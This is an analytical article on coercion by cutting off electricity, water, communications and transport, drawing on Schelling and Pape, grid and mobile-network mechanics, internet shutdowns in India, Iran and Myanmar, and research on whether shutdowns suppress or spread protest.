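# Cutting off power, water, communications and transport as coercion without ground forces

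## Cutting off services as a means of pressure

Governments, armies and sometimes companies put pressure on people by withdrawing something they depend on, such as electricity, running water, phone service, fuel or road access. A cut-off is the deliberate withdrawal, blocking or destruction of such a service. The practice is as old as siege warfare, but modern networks allow it to be done from a distance. Engineers in a control room can cut power to a region, and a few telecom companies can take most of a country off the internet overnight.

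Can someone who controls power, water, communications and transport rule people without ground forces, meaning soldiers, police, militia or guards physically present where people live or work? Ruling takes more than hurting people, because a ruler needs them to keep paying taxes, turning up for work, handing over suspects and staying away from protests. Most rulers have kept armed men nearby for when orders alone fail.

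### Coercion and brute force

The usual starting point is "The Diplomacy of Violence", the opening chapter of economist Thomas Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. Schelling distinguished two uses of force. With enough strength, an army can use brute force to take what it wants, whatever the other side wishes. It can also use force to hurt the other side, which gains nothing directly and works only if the victim changes course to stop or prevent the pain.

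Coercion means making someone comply by threatening or inflicting harm that will stop if they do. The sender is the party that imposes the harm (here, the cut-off), and the target is the party whose compliance it wants. Schelling argued that coercion requires the target to know what the sender wants and to believe that giving it will end the harm, since someone who expects to die whatever he does has no reason to cooperate.

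Schelling also argued that brute force can accomplish only what needs no collaboration. A policeman who uses a painful arm hold to take a man to jail still needs the man to walk. Cutting off services has the same limit, because nearly everything a ruler wants from a population is something the population has to do. Cutting off power, for example, does not collect a tax and at most makes refusing to pay unpleasant.

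In the big European wars that Schelling discussed, an army generally had to defeat the opposing army before it could do anything decisive to the civilians behind it. He called military victory "the price of admission" and thought nuclear weapons had removed this requirement. Cutting off services can also affect households without a military victory, though on a far smaller scale. Earlier attempts at pressure from a distance include Britain's use of aircraft in the 1920s and 1930s to punish tribes in Arabia until they submitted.

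Scholars of air power have long disagreed about whether this kind of coercion can win without ground forces. In *Hammer and Anvil* (2022), the political scientist Robert Pape writes that one camp expects victory from bombing a handful of key targets, with few or no ground forces, while another argues that only ground forces can take and hold territory. Pape takes a middle position. He thinks aircraft can do most of what it takes to win, usually with an army putting pressure on the enemy at the same time. In the 40 air campaigns he studied, hurting civilians rarely if ever made a government give in.

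### Punishment and incapacitation

*The Art of Commitment*, the second chapter of Schelling's *Arms and Influence*, says that a landlord who wants a tenant out seldom uses force. Instead, he turns off the water and electricity and waits until the tenant, living with candles and unflushed toilets, decides to leave. This is punishment, meaning a cut-off intended to hurt the target until it concedes.

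Incapacitation means cutting off a service to stop the target from acting, whether or not it concedes. Jail does the same to a burglar, who cannot break into houses from a cell even if he agrees to nothing. Shutting off mobile data so that protesters cannot find one another is incapacitation. Keeping a city offline until its leaders call off the protests is punishment, although phone users see the same loss of service.

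Schelling observed that a jail meant to restrain criminals succeeds when it holds many of them, while a jail meant to frighten people out of crime succeeds when hardly anyone has to go there. Similarly, a threat to cut off services as punishment works best if the sender never has to carry it out. A cutoff meant to incapacitate the target works only while the service stays off, so the sender must keep it off for as long as the target might act.

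(Pape's term for incapacitation is "denial". He counts it as a form of coercion, because an opponent who sees that he cannot win has a reason to give up. An incapacitating cut-off with no demand attached is closer to what Schelling meant by brute force.)

Real cases often combine punishment with disruption of the enemy's ability to function. Schelling noted that the 1940 raids on London were pure pain to the people being bombed, while Churchill saw them as a cause of inefficiency because they delayed trains and frightened workers. He thought it had never been clear whether the blockades of the two world wars were meant to make life unendurable or to starve the enemy's forces of supplies. Governments saw no need to choose between these aims as long as either result would do. But an outside observer judging whether a cut-off worked has to consider them separately, because a blackout can fail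 completely as punishment and still stop a ministry from functioning.

### From access to obedience

For a cut-off to produce obedience, the sender has to get through six steps:

1. Gain access to the service, by owning it, commanding its operator (the company or agency that runs it), breaking in, or getting within range.
2. Cut it.
3. Hold the cut-off, which means keeping the service off despite repair, substitutes and refusal by staff.
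4. Cause harm. Buffers, meaning stored supply or backup equipment, delay this step.
5. Make a demand.
6. Obtain compliance.

The demand can come before or after services are cut, but in a threat it comes first. Incapacitating an opponent is less ambitious than coercing one because it requires neither a demand nor compliance.

Schelling gives an example of a supply cut-off that worked. In June 1945, French forces under Charles de Gaulle had occupied a province in northern Italy, against Allied plans, and had announced that they would treat any attempt to dislodge them as hostile. President Truman notified de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it withdrew from the Aosta Valley. The army depended completely on those supplies, and Schelling reports that the message brought results. Truman already controlled the supplies, and the cut-off was easy to maintain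 because the French had no substitute. The demand named one place, and anyone could check whether the troops had left it. It also went to a man who could order them out. No one person can give such an order to a population of millions, which is one reason to be careful about applying the Aosta case to the government of a city.

Truman wanted de Gaulle to do something. Schelling called this "compellence" and considered it harder than deterrence, which means keeping someone from starting something. The sender usually has to begin the harm and keep it up until the target acts, so it must be able to withstand the effects on itself for that long. The demand needs a deadline that gives the target enough time to comply but not so much that it can ignore the demand. The target also has to believe that a second demand will not follow the first. This seems especially hard to establish when the sender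 permanently controls a city's water, because the control that makes the threat believable also lets the sender repeat it.

As Schelling pointed out, stopping supplies does very little on the first day and not much more on the second. This can help the coercer, because there may be no single moment of violence that demands a response, but it also gives the target time to ration, repair and find another supplier.

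### Five routes to a cut-off

The simplest way for a government to cut off communications is to order the phone companies it licenses to stop service, which their own technicians then do. This has become routine. An internet shutdown is a deliberate disruption of internet or mobile service for a place, a group or a whole country. *Digital Hopes, Real Power* (York, 2026), a history from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, reports 304 internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, and the total for 2025 was higher.

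In a supplier lockout, a provider outside the target's chain of command stops supplying fuel, spare parts, software or a satellite link, as Truman did. This requires almost nobody on the ground, but it works only if the target has no other supplier.

The third route is computer intrusion. Operators use industrial control systems, which are computers that monitor and operate equipment such as breakers, pumps and valves. For many years these systems were not connected to other networks, according to the *Reliability Primer* (2024), a guide by the staff of the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). Utilities have since linked many of them to office networks and the internet, which could let an intruder in from another country.

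Destruction from a distance uses missiles, drones or bombs, as in Russia's campaign against Ukraine's power grid. A blockade of inputs stops what a service needs to run, such as coal for power stations, diesel for pumps, chlorine for waterworks or lorries for shops, without attacking the service directly. Blockades have traditionally needed many people on ships or at checkpoints.

Ways of cutting off a service differ in whether the sender can undo the harm, which matters a good deal for coercion. A government that ordered a shutdown can order the service restored within hours of getting its way. If the sender has wrecked the equipment, it can offer only to stop wrecking more, and the target goes without service for weeks even if it concedes at once. That weakens the bargain Schelling described, because conceding brings the target less relief. This is less of a drawback if the aim was to incapacitate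 the target.

### Why a grid has to balance

Utilities still cannot cheaply store electricity in very large quantities, so power stations have to produce it as people use it. FERC compares the grid to a tank of water. Generation flows in, demand flows out, and the water level represents the grid's frequency, the number of cycles per second of the alternating current (60 in North America, 50 in Europe). When a large power station drops out, the frequency falls across the whole grid. Losing one big generator in Kentucky can cause a dip from Miami to Toronto.

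Automatic controls on the remaining generators and the momentum of their spinning turbines cover small gaps between electricity supply and demand within a fraction of a second. If the gap is too big, relays disconnect blocks of customers to keep power on for the rest. If that fails, generators start disconnecting automatically to avoid damage, which deepens the shortage and causes more of them to disconnect, in what engineers call a cascade. *Russia and Ukraine Pummel Each Other's Energy Infrastructure* (Lapatina, 2025) reports that Russian missiles set off a cascade in November 2022 that left much of Ukraine without power for at least 12 hours.

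An attacker can black out a country without hitting every power station. Cutting power to one district while leaving the next one lit is harder, because someone must keep the rest of the grid in balance.

Substations sit between power stations and customers. They contain transformers, which change the voltage, and circuit breakers, which are switches that can disconnect a high-voltage line. Most have no staff on site. Operators in control rooms monitor conditions across a utility's territory and keep supply matched to demand. If the equipment is intact, they can often close an opened breaker again quickly. A destroyed high-voltage transformer can take much longer to replace, because many have a unique design and take a long time to build.

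### How a phone reaches the internet

A phone sends its traffic by radio to a nearby mast, which serves one or more of a country's few mobile operators. The operator carries the traffic over its own lines to its core network, then hands it to other networks at exchange points or, for foreign sites, through international gateways where the long-distance cables come in. Networks announce to each other which addresses they can reach. If an operator withdraws its announcements, outside traffic cannot reach its customers.

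A shutdown is easier to order when fewer companies control these narrow points. Egypt had 214 internet providers at the time of its 2011 uprising, but a handful of them controlled the bandwidth, according to *Freedom on the Net 2012* (2012). At 12:34 a.m. on 28 January 2011, five providers shut down their networks. According to EFF, this left about 7% of the country connected, including customers of Noor, which hosted the stock exchange.

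Jim Cowie, who tracked Egypt's internet outage at the monitoring firm Renesys, proposed a rough test of how easily a country's internet can be cut off, quoted in Discover's *How Egypt Shut Down the Web*: "How many phone calls would I have to make to shut it down?" For Egypt the answer was a few, all to companies holding government licences. Cowie thought a shutdown probably could not be done in the United States or Canada, because most of the people called would not listen.

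The test also works for electricity. FERC counts about 101 American organisations that balance supply and demand in their own areas, and 174 that operate transmission lines. Roughly 16 reliability coordinators oversee them and have authority to act in emergencies, so the number of calls needed depends on whether these organisations would obey the coordinators.

### When the power fails, other services follow

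Waterworks pump water through treatment and, in most towns, up into towers or hillside reservoirs, from which it runs down to the taps. In a blackout the pumps stop unless the operator has generators. The taps keep running until the stored water is gone, though upper floors that rely on a building's own pump may lose water immediately.

Mobile masts run down in a similar way, and the Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 produced unusually good measurements of this. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European transmission operators, traced the accidental blackout to a combination of faults that included poor voltage control and generators disconnecting in quick succession. Nearly 60 million people live in the two countries it hit, and UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) reports that the last supplies returned after around 17 hours.

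When Portugal and Spain lost power, trains, lifts, traffic lights and card payments failed at once, according to Beck Peccoz (2025) in *Portugal and Spain blackout and its recovery*. Mobile data lasted about two hours and calls about four, which is consistent with the two to eight hours of battery life that INESC TEC's *The blackout that left millions unreachable across the Iberian Peninsula* gives for Portuguese base stations. By that evening, more than one in three Portuguese mobile users had no service at all, as measured by Kehoe (2025) in *From Vulnerability to Resilience*. Losses varied widely by operator. More than 90% of subscribers to DIGI, a newer operator with little battery backup, had lost their signal within four hours, while the share at MEO, which had invested in large battery reserves, peaked at just over 16%.

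Diesel generators keep services running longer, provided someone can refill them. Beck Peccoz explained that this was difficult in Iberia because petrol stations had no power and traffic jams blocked the tanker lorries.

The internet's core held up much better than people's access to it. Hohlfeld's *When the Lights Went Out* reports that traffic at four large exchange points fell by between 33% and 70% within minutes but never stopped. Hours later, backup generators in one large data centre began to fail, which disrupted global routing more than the blackout itself had.

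A sender using a blackout as punishment needs the target to hear the demand and be able to answer it, but by the first evening a large share of the population may have no working phone. After that, the sender can reach them only through battery radios or by sending someone in person.

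## How governments shut down the internet in India, Iran and Myanmar

Access Now, a digital-rights group, and its partners counted at least 313 internet shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, the highest total since they began counting in 2016. Rosson and Anthonio's *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* lists 95 in Myanmar and 65 in India, together just over half the total. Pakistan had 20, Russia 19 and Iran 11.

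These totals are a poor measure of severity. An afternoon without mobile data in one Indian district adds as much to the count as a blackout of a whole country. Access Now counts each exam period once, so Iraq's six entries cover 36 nationwide disruptions and another 16 in Iraqi Kurdistan. The count also includes blocks on single apps and cut-offs that a foreign army or government imposed from across a border.

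The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, keeps a separate and much shorter list. Mitchell's *Tracking Internet Shutdown, 2019—2025* reports 916 events in 61 countries over those seven years. About 71% lasted a day or less, and 95% ended within 30 days. Among national shutdowns, 83% ended within a day. By contrast, the blocks on particular services that are still in force have a median age of more than 900 days.

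Governments order many of the short shutdowns for reasons other than coercion. In 2025, 59 of the shutdowns on the Internet Society's list were meant to stop pupils cheating in exams. Conflict was the most common trigger in Access Now's data, with 125 cases, followed by protests and political instability, with 64. The shutdowns in Kashmir, Manipur, Iran and rural Myanmar are among the small minority that lasted weeks, months or years.

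Internet shutdowns may also spread between neighbours. Among countries with no previously recorded shutdown, 9.5% imposed one in the year after a bordering country did, compared with about 1% of those whose neighbours had not. Mitchell cautions that this does not prove that countries copied each other, since neighbours often share the same wars and crises.

### India: who signs the order

India accounts for nearly half of the events on the Internet Society's list, including 404 regional shutdowns. It also has the most formal procedure of the three countries. In November 2024 the national government replaced its 2017 rules with the Temporary Suspension of Telecommunication Services Rules, which allow a suspension in a public emergency or in the interest of public safety. The national or state home secretary, the civil servant in charge of policing and internal security, normally signs the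 order. If there is no time to reach the home secretary, an authorised official of at least joint secretary rank can sign instead, but the order lapses unless the home secretary confirms it within 24 hours.

In India, a shutdown order must give reasons, name the area and last no more than 15 days. A police officer of superintendent rank or above delivers it to the phone companies, which must have designated staff to receive such orders. Company engineers then turn off data on the masts serving the named districts. Calls still work in most Indian shutdowns, so a phone can show full signal but load nothing over mobile data. Home broadband often keeps working too.

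In India, a review committee has to check within five days whether a shutdown order was lawful. A state's committee consists of the chief secretary and two other senior officials of the same government that imposed the shutdown, and it includes no judge. The rules don't limit the number of consecutive orders.

The main legal restraint in India comes from a case that Anuradha Bhasin, executive editor of the *Kashmir Times*, brought after the 2019 shutdown in Kashmir stopped her from publishing. In January 2020 the Supreme Court held that the constitution protects online speech and trade. It ruled that a suspension must be necessary and proportionate and cannot be indefinite, and that the government must publish its orders so that people can challenge them. The court left Kashmir's restrictions in place and told the authorities to review their own orders. They did so and kept most of the restrictions.

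States have followed the judgment unevenly. Human Rights Watch and India's Internet Freedom Foundation found in 2023 that 18 states had shut down the internet at least once in the previous three years, and that 11 of them had not published the orders. Publication is central to the ruling because a shop owner who cannot obtain the order has little to challenge in court. District officials have also cut service under general public-order powers, although the suspension rules do not give them that authority. India's requirement to publish is still unusual. Rosson and Anthonio write that authorities elsewhere acknowledged only a third of the protest shutdowns in 2025.

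The Kashmir shutdown began on the night of 4 August 2019, hours before the national government revoked the special constitutional status of Jammu and Kashmir. Officials cut mobile phones, landlines and internet access together. They restored landlines over the following weeks and calls on contract mobiles in October. Mobile data returned in January 2020, but only at 2G speeds, too slow for video, and only for a whitelist of approved websites, which had 301 entries by the end of that month. The authorities dropped the whitelist in March 2020 but did not restore 4G across the territory until February 2021, 18 months after the first order.

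In Manipur, a state on the border with Myanmar, the government cut mobile data on 3 May 2023 as fighting broke out between the Meitei and Kuki-Zo communities, and cut broadband the next day. Officials kept renewing the suspension, often for five days at a time, so the shutdown could last seven months without any order needing to exceed the 15-day limit. The government restored mobile data on 23 September, cut it again three days later when photographs of two murdered students circulated, and did not restore it to most of the state until December. It imposed further shutdowns in parts of the state in 2024 and 2025.

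From July 2023, Manipur also let households and businesses have broadband back if they used a fixed internet address, shared no Wi-Fi, removed any software for evading blocks and signed an agreement to follow the rules. The subscriber was then personally responsible for anything done over the connection.

The stated purpose of Indian shutdown orders is usually to stop rumours, incitement and the gathering of mobs. The orders include no conditions the population could meet to restore service. At least as written, their purpose is incapacitation, and the people of Kashmir could not have ended the cut-off by making concessions.

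### Iran: closing the gateways

Iran's internet connects to the rest of the world through two gateways. The state's Telecommunication Infrastructure Company (TIC) carries most of the traffic, while a research institute, IPM, mainly serves universities. Aceto, Persico and Pescapè (2026) add in *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* that the government controls all the major phone operators in one way or another. The government therefore has to give the order to only a few companies, and none is likely to refuse. Iran does not publish these orders, but officials attributed the November 2019 shutdown to the Supreme National Security Council, the country's top security body.

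Behind the gateways lies the National Information Network, a state-run domestic internet. It lets the authorities cut foreign traffic while Iranians continue to use local websites, banks and messaging apps. How much of it they left running has varied a good deal:

| Shutdown | What the authorities cut | What stayed up | Length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2019 | Foreign traffic on mobile and fixed lines | Patchy access, mostly to the domestic network | 6 or 12 days, depending on the count |
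| September 2022 | Mobile networks, at night | Fixed lines | About 100 hours over two weeks |
| June 2025 | About 90% of international traffic | Some domestic access and approved foreign traffic | About two weeks |
| January 2026 | Almost everything at first, including domestic services | About 3% of networks still answered from abroad | 10 to 21 days, depending on the count |
| 28 February to 26 May 2026 | Foreign traffic for nearly everyone | The domestic network and approved users | 88 days |

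In 2019, during protests over petrol prices, Iranian operators mainly withdrew their route announcements. In June 2025, during the war with Israel, the authorities left the routes in place and filtered traffic at the national gateway, so conventional monitoring systems still showed the country as connected. The government said it was defending itself against cyberattacks.

The shutdown of January 2026 began with local outages. From 29 December, as protests spread from Tehran's shopkeepers to other cities, users in some commercial and protest areas lost service while people nearby stayed online. Phones appeared to be connected, but apps did not load. Engineers were apparently cutting service at individual masts or exchanges, and the losses were too local to stand out in national figures.

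On 8 January, at 11:42 UTC (mid-afternoon in Tehran), TIC began withdrawing routes for IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses. Few people would have noticed, since IPv6 carries less than 1% of Iran's incoming traffic. At 16:30, in the evening in Tehran, traffic on the older system, IPv4, began to fall steeply. By 18:45 it had almost stopped, disconnecting a country of 90 million people.

After the shutdown, about 98% of Iran's IPv4 address space was still in the global routing tables, so foreign networks had a path to Iran. But the share of Iranian networks responding to test signals from abroad fell to about 3%, because TIC's filters at the border discarded incoming traffic. Filtering makes it easier to be selective, because the authorities can admit a particular company or website by changing a filter, without reopening a whole network.

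At first the shutdown in Iran was hardly selective. Aceto and colleagues write that the authorities also took down the domestic network, landlines and even the privileged SIM cards that normally exempt officials from censorship. The Internet Society recorded that the main Iranian news agencies' websites became unreachable. *From War to Sovereignty* (2026), a report by IODA, the internet outage monitor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, calls this a rushed, "blunt force" reaction. The shutdown came as security forces killed thousands of protesters and bystanders within two days, according to Human Rights Watch (2026).

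Estimates of how long the January shutdown lasted range from about ten days to 21, depending on what counts as its end. Aceto and colleagues end it on 18 January, after about ten days, when monitors saw the first traffic return. That recovery soon faded, and a lasting one began only on 26 January, so IODA gives nearly 20 days and Human Rights Watch 21. The later date seems closer to what most Iranians experienced.

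Even then, traffic recovered to only about a quarter of its earlier level. Google search, Gmail, the main app stores, ChatGPT and Google Maps worked because the authorities had whitelisted them. WhatsApp, which had generally been accessible before the shutdown, was now blocked, and users needed a virtual private network (VPN) to reach it. A VPN is software that hides which sites and services people use by sending their traffic through an encrypted connection to a server abroad.

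This lasted a month. On 28 February the United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran, and at about 07:00 UTC the country went offline again. A day later, connectivity was about 1% of its normal level. This time the domestic network stayed up. By late April the authorities had restored Google's search page on it, but the results led only to content hosted inside Iran. On the shutdown's 59th day, test signals from abroad still reached only 3% of networks.

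### Keeping chosen users online

A shutdown hurts the government that orders it, because banks, exporters, ministries, newspapers and the government's own supporters need the internet. Exempting the users it depends on most helps the government keep the shutdown going longer.

Senior Iranian officials already had SIM cards with unrestricted access. After the January shutdown, the Tehran Chamber of Commerce ran a trial that extended access to businesses. Applicants had to prove their identity in person, register a fixed internet address and sign a pledge not to misuse the connection. The terms closely resembled those in Manipur two and a half years earlier, and in both places users had to accept surveillance to get service.

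On 14 April, in the seventh week of the wartime shutdown, the Iranian government unveiled Internet Pro, which gave approved businesses and state bodies access to the global internet. Under public pressure, it also extended privileged SIM cards to some professions (NPR, *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions*, 2026). Everyone else had only the domestic network, where users complained of poor service and heavy censorship.

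The exemptions protected trade, but they also let the government's side of the story reach the world while most Iranians could not answer. ASL19's *Internet Shutdown For The Many, Access For The Few* (2026) examined social media accounts that kept posting through the shutdowns and found nearly 40,000 posts from the wartime shutdown. The posts came from state media, members of parliament, military-focused channels and pro-government users, a wider range of accounts than in January.

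### What the shutdowns cost Iran

In January Iran's communications minister, Sattar Hashemi, said the shutdown was costing the economy $35.7 million a day, according to the encyclopedia article *2026 Internet blackout in Iran*. The article also reports an 80% drop in online sales. The daily loss works out at about 40 cents per Iranian, but it fell mainly on the roughly 10 million people whose jobs, by Hashemi's count, depend on an internet connection. If they bore all of it, they lost an average of more than $3.50 each per day.

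Estimates from outside the government are similar for direct losses. FactNameh, a Persian-language fact-checking site that IODA cites, estimated that the wartime shutdown cost around $40 million a day. Afshin Kolahi, a member of Iran's Chamber of Commerce, put direct losses at $30–40 million a day and thought indirect losses were probably twice as large. Over 88 days, his figures come to roughly $3 billion in direct losses, or about $8–11 billion with indirect losses included.

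All of these numbers are uncertain. Iran was also suffering from inflation, air strikes on major industries and an American blockade of its ports, and nobody can say exactly which sales were lost to the shutdown and which to these other causes. The estimates of direct losses agree closely, but that may only be because they draw on the same original calculation.

Tiered access doesn't appear to have saved much money. Estimates of daily losses in April are about as high as the minister's for January, when the authorities had cut far more. Internet Pro had barely started in April, so it may have helped later. But part of the problem is that connecting a firm doesn't connect its customers. An exporter with a special line can still send invoices, while an online shop loses its business if its customers are offline. IODA describes digital retail as having collapsed even with some firms connected.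 To protect that part of the economy, the government would have to reconnect most of the people it was trying to keep apart.

Kashmir's losses are also hard to attribute to the communications shutdown alone. The local chamber of commerce estimated them at about $2.4 billion for the first four months after August 2019, but curfews and shop closures were also in place during that period.

Exemptions also do governments political damage. *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (Digital Impact Lab, 2026) reviewed 7,360 posts on X about Iran's internet and found users asking why certain institutions had stayed online if security required everyone to disconnect. Some of the posts looked coordinated, but the complaint had also appeared in earlier months. Users also accused the bodies that filter the internet of profiting from VPN sales. One recalled going four or five days without internet to save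 for the next connection. Estimates of the VPN trade's value differ almost ninefold, and the report treats them only as evidence of what people believe.

### Iran's internet since the reopening

The decision to end the wartime shutdown divided the Iranian state. A new special committee voted to restore access, and the Administrative Court of Justice then tried to suspend the committee's authority, according to *The Illusion of Reconnection* (2026) by Filterwatch, a group that monitors Iranian censorship. Connections began to return on 26 May, slowly and unevenly. A month later, users complained that speeds were lower than before, and *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks* (Habibinia, 2026) reported that Instagram and TikTok were very hard to reach even with a VPN.

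Reports from the autumn differ on whether Iran was easing or tightening its control of the internet. On 8 September the Azerbaijani news site Vesti.az reported that Iran had restored international access to its level before the latest restrictions. It also quoted the first vice-president, Mohammad Reza Aref, as calling filtering ineffective and harmful to security because so many people use VPNs to get round it. The same month, lawmakers received a draft bill to tighten censorship and limit access. RFE/RL's *Iran Moves To Tighten Grip On The Internet With New Bill* described it as similar to an earlier bill that was dropped because of controversy. In October, Radio Farda reported that a government spokesperson had told reporters the authorities were deliberately slowing the internet because of the continuing war and the threat of cyberattacks.

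Most Iranians are back online as of early December 2026, on a filtered and often slow connection. *Iran's Internet* (Novak, 2026), an article on an opposition site dated 1 December, describes rising prices, restricted access and a lucrative black market in VPNs. Tiered access remains a policy after the shutdown. Mohammad Amin Aghamiri, the head of the state's cyberspace council, said in October that traders, researchers, journalists and other selected groups should keep protected international access whenever the government restricts it for everyone else.

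### Myanmar: townships with no end date

Myanmar's military cut phone and internet service early on 1 February 2021, while soldiers were detaining Aung San Suu Kyi and other elected leaders. The communications ministry then ordered operators to block Facebook, later turned off all data for a day, and then began cutting the internet every night from 1 a.m. to 9 a.m. By mid-March the military had cut mobile data nationwide, and in early April it cut wireless broadband too. People with a fixed line could still get online during the day.

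For two weeks the public could read many of these orders because Telenor, a Norwegian company that ran one of the four mobile networks, posted each directive on its website, usually with the article of the 2013 telecommunications law that the ministry relied on. In mid-February the company said it could no longer do so. It sold its Myanmar business the following year.

The generals soon restored some internet access to help the economy. From late spring, mobile users could reach a whitelist of services, including banking apps, and general mobile data then returned to the cities. But armed resistance was growing in the countryside, and from about September 2021 the military turned off mobile data in whole townships, the districts that make up Myanmar's regions and states. Most were in the north and west, where it was losing ground. It did not publish an order or an end date.

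Suu Kyi's own government had used the same method before the coup, cutting mobile data in nine townships in June 2019 during fighting in Rakhine and Chin states. Most of the townships stayed without it for well over a year. The military restored their service two days after the coup, while it was restricting service elsewhere in the country.

Local shutdowns have since become part of the fighting. Rosson and Anthonio report that in late January 2025 military forces cut internet and phone lines in Tamu, a township on the Indian border, while carrying out air strikes on nearby towns. The shutdown took away residents' means of warning each other, so they treated the loss of signal as a warning. An aid worker said that they watched their phones as closely as the sky: "the moment the signal drops, we immediately take cover in underground shelters."

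Many places in Myanmar would have no service even if the military lifted its shutdown orders. Shelling and air strikes have wrecked masts and the power lines that feed them, and resistance groups have blown up many masts belonging to Mytel, an operator the military partly owns. Repair crews often cannot reach the sites or get diesel for generators. Resistance forces also restrict the internet in areas they hold, citing security. Residents of such a township may have no one to bargain with for reconnection, because no single party can restore it.

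This makes Myanmar's 95 shutdowns hard to check. From abroad, a mast switched off by an engineer looks the same as one that has run out of fuel. Mitchell notes that public traffic data are limited for very local cuts and for regions with few measuring devices, and that the Internet Society has created an "unconfirmed" category for such cases. The true number of shutdowns could be higher, and some of the known outages may have been caused more by damage than by an order.

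### Satellite terminals and the electricity threat

Starlink, the satellite internet service run by the American company SpaceX, bypasses the companies that receive these orders. A customer's terminal sends its signal directly to satellites, without using a local mast or national gateway. Governments and armed groups have started targeting the terminals. Access Now recorded 14 cut-offs of low-orbit satellite service in seven countries in 2025, including Iran and Myanmar, up from four in 2024. SpaceX can also withdraw service itself, and in October 2025 it disabled more than 2,500 terminals near suspected online-fraud compounds in Myanmar.

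Iran bans Starlink. Using or possessing a terminal carries six months to two years in prison, and importing or distributing one carries up to five years. An added espionage charge can bring the death penalty. According to a telecoms expert in Tehran quoted in the Dominican Republic Post's *Iran targets Starlink as ‘tool of war’* (2026), a reprint from Al Jazeera, the authorities jam the signal, broadcast false GPS positions, which slows the setup of new terminals, and look for Starlink addresses among visitors to Iranian websites. They also search for terminals with patrols and drones, and raid shops that sell them. Aghamiri said that one of the authorities' systems for cutting off Starlink had been used during the January protests.

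The state needed only a few engineers to close the gateway, but it has had to send people back onto the streets to search for satellite terminals, one neighbourhood at a time.

On 30 September 2026 Mohammad Hafez Hakami, an Iranian deputy communications minister, said that if Starlink came into widespread use, the state would no longer be able to cut the internet in a crisis and would have to cut off the country's electricity completely. According to one Persian-language account, he also called Starlink's spread the final nail in the coffin of the Islamic Republic's governance.

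Digital Impact Lab reads the statement as an attempt to discourage people from buying terminals, and found no other official who had repeated it. Carrying out the threat of a national blackout would stop banks, hospitals, water pumps and the government's own offices, while a terminal with a battery or a generator might stay online. It would also make the whitelist useless, since the privileged SIM cards and the domestic network would stop working once the masts and data centres ran out of backup power.

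## What internet shutdowns do to protest, and who was on the streets

Iran's protests largely died down in the two weeks after the internet shutdown of 8 January 2026. The shutdown may have helped to end them, but security forces also killed thousands of people in its first two days. Since 2011, researchers have studied whether shutdowns reduce resistance, and they still disagree. Whether a shutdown would do so with no armed men nearby is harder to study, because governments facing an uprising almost never cut the internet without also sending police or soldiers.

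### Egypt and the backfire argument

The idea that shutdowns backfire owes a lot to Navid Hassanpour, a graduate student in political science at Yale during Egypt's 2011 uprising. He argued that the shutdown of 28 January spread the protests instead of stopping them. According to a CBS News article on his paper, the protests had centred on Tahrir Square in Cairo, but so many sprang up elsewhere that the government brought in the army. President Hosni Mubarak resigned two weeks later.

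Hassanpour explained this with a threshold model, which Slee (2011) summarised in a critical blog post. Each person joins a protest once enough of the people around them have joined, and a few will go out whatever anyone else does. For example, someone who joins when a quarter of their contacts have joined might follow 40 people online, two of whom are protesting, and so stay at home. If the internet goes down and they can see only four neighbours, including those same two, half of the people they can see are protesting, so they go out too.

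In comments that Gizmodo reprinted, Hassanpour also thought that the shutdown drew in people who had ignored the unrest until their phones stopped working and sent others outside to find out what was happening. Gerbaudo (2013), in *The 'Kill Switch' as 'Suicide Switch'*, likewise argued that the blackout helped to mobilise people.

This is a lot to conclude from one day in one country. 28 January was a Friday, and organisers had already called for mass protests after midday prayers, when crowds leave mosques all over Cairo, so the protests would probably have been more scattered than before even with working phones. Hassanpour also measured how widely protests were dispersed, not how many people took part. The government restored the internet on 2 February, nine days before Mubarak fell. By then crowds had overwhelmed the police, and the soldiers who replaced them mostly did not shoot.

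### Syria: shutdowns as part of an offensive

In *Pulling the plug* (2015), the political scientist Anita Gohdes compared daily counts of documented killings by the Syrian government with the dates of nationwide internet outages between March 2011 and September 2013, during the country's civil war. Killings were 26.3% higher on the day before an outage and 8.6% higher during it, according to Wilson Quarterly's *War in the age of the smartphone*. The increase was clearest in areas where government troops were fighting armed opposition groups.

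To check that this was not a coincidence, Gohdes moved each outage by up to 30 days in either direction and reran the analysis, and the false dates showed no effect. In *Syria* (Myers West, 2015), an interview for EFF, she said that killings did not rise after the outages, which they might have done if the outages had provoked protests that the army then put down. She attributes the killings to larger attacks rather than to the outages themselves. She thinks the army cut communications as part of those attacks so that armed groups that relied on the internet to coordinate and locate targets could not respond as well.

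Gohdes also tested whether the government was using the outages to hide atrocities. She used the overlap between several organisations' lists of the dead to estimate how many victims appeared on none of them. She found no sign that the share of unrecorded deaths rose during outages.

Shutdowns also hampered the Syrian government, which used the internet to find its opponents. *Repression Technology* (2020), a later article by Gohdes, compared different parts of Syria and linked restricted access to more indiscriminate violence. Gohdes (2014) had earlier estimated that about one in four killings targeted a particular person where the internet worked fully, and fewer than one in ten where there was none. The government could spy on users and pick people out where it provided access, and relied more on shelling and bombing where it did not. A full shutdown therefore makes it harder to control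 a population with few personnel, because it cuts off the information needed for selective arrests.

### India and Africa

India has had enough shutdowns for researchers to compare hundreds of cases. In *Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (a bandh is a general strike), Rydzak (2019) found that shutdowns were much more strongly associated with increases in violent protest than in peaceful protest. Rydzak told HuffPost India that violence roughly quadrupled compared with times when networks were up, but warned that the exact increase was hard to establish. In Rydzak's interpretation, people who cannot plan a peaceful march turn to rioting, which needs less coordination.

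Belenkov and Sedashov (2025), in *A cork or a faucet?*, used smaller areas and shorter periods. They tested whether a shutdown in an Indian district predicted the number of protests there the next day, using data from 2016 to 2022. Where their models gave a statistically significant result, protests increased. But they had no attendance figures, and they point out that a shutdown might break one large protest into several small ones with fewer people in total, which a government might welcome.

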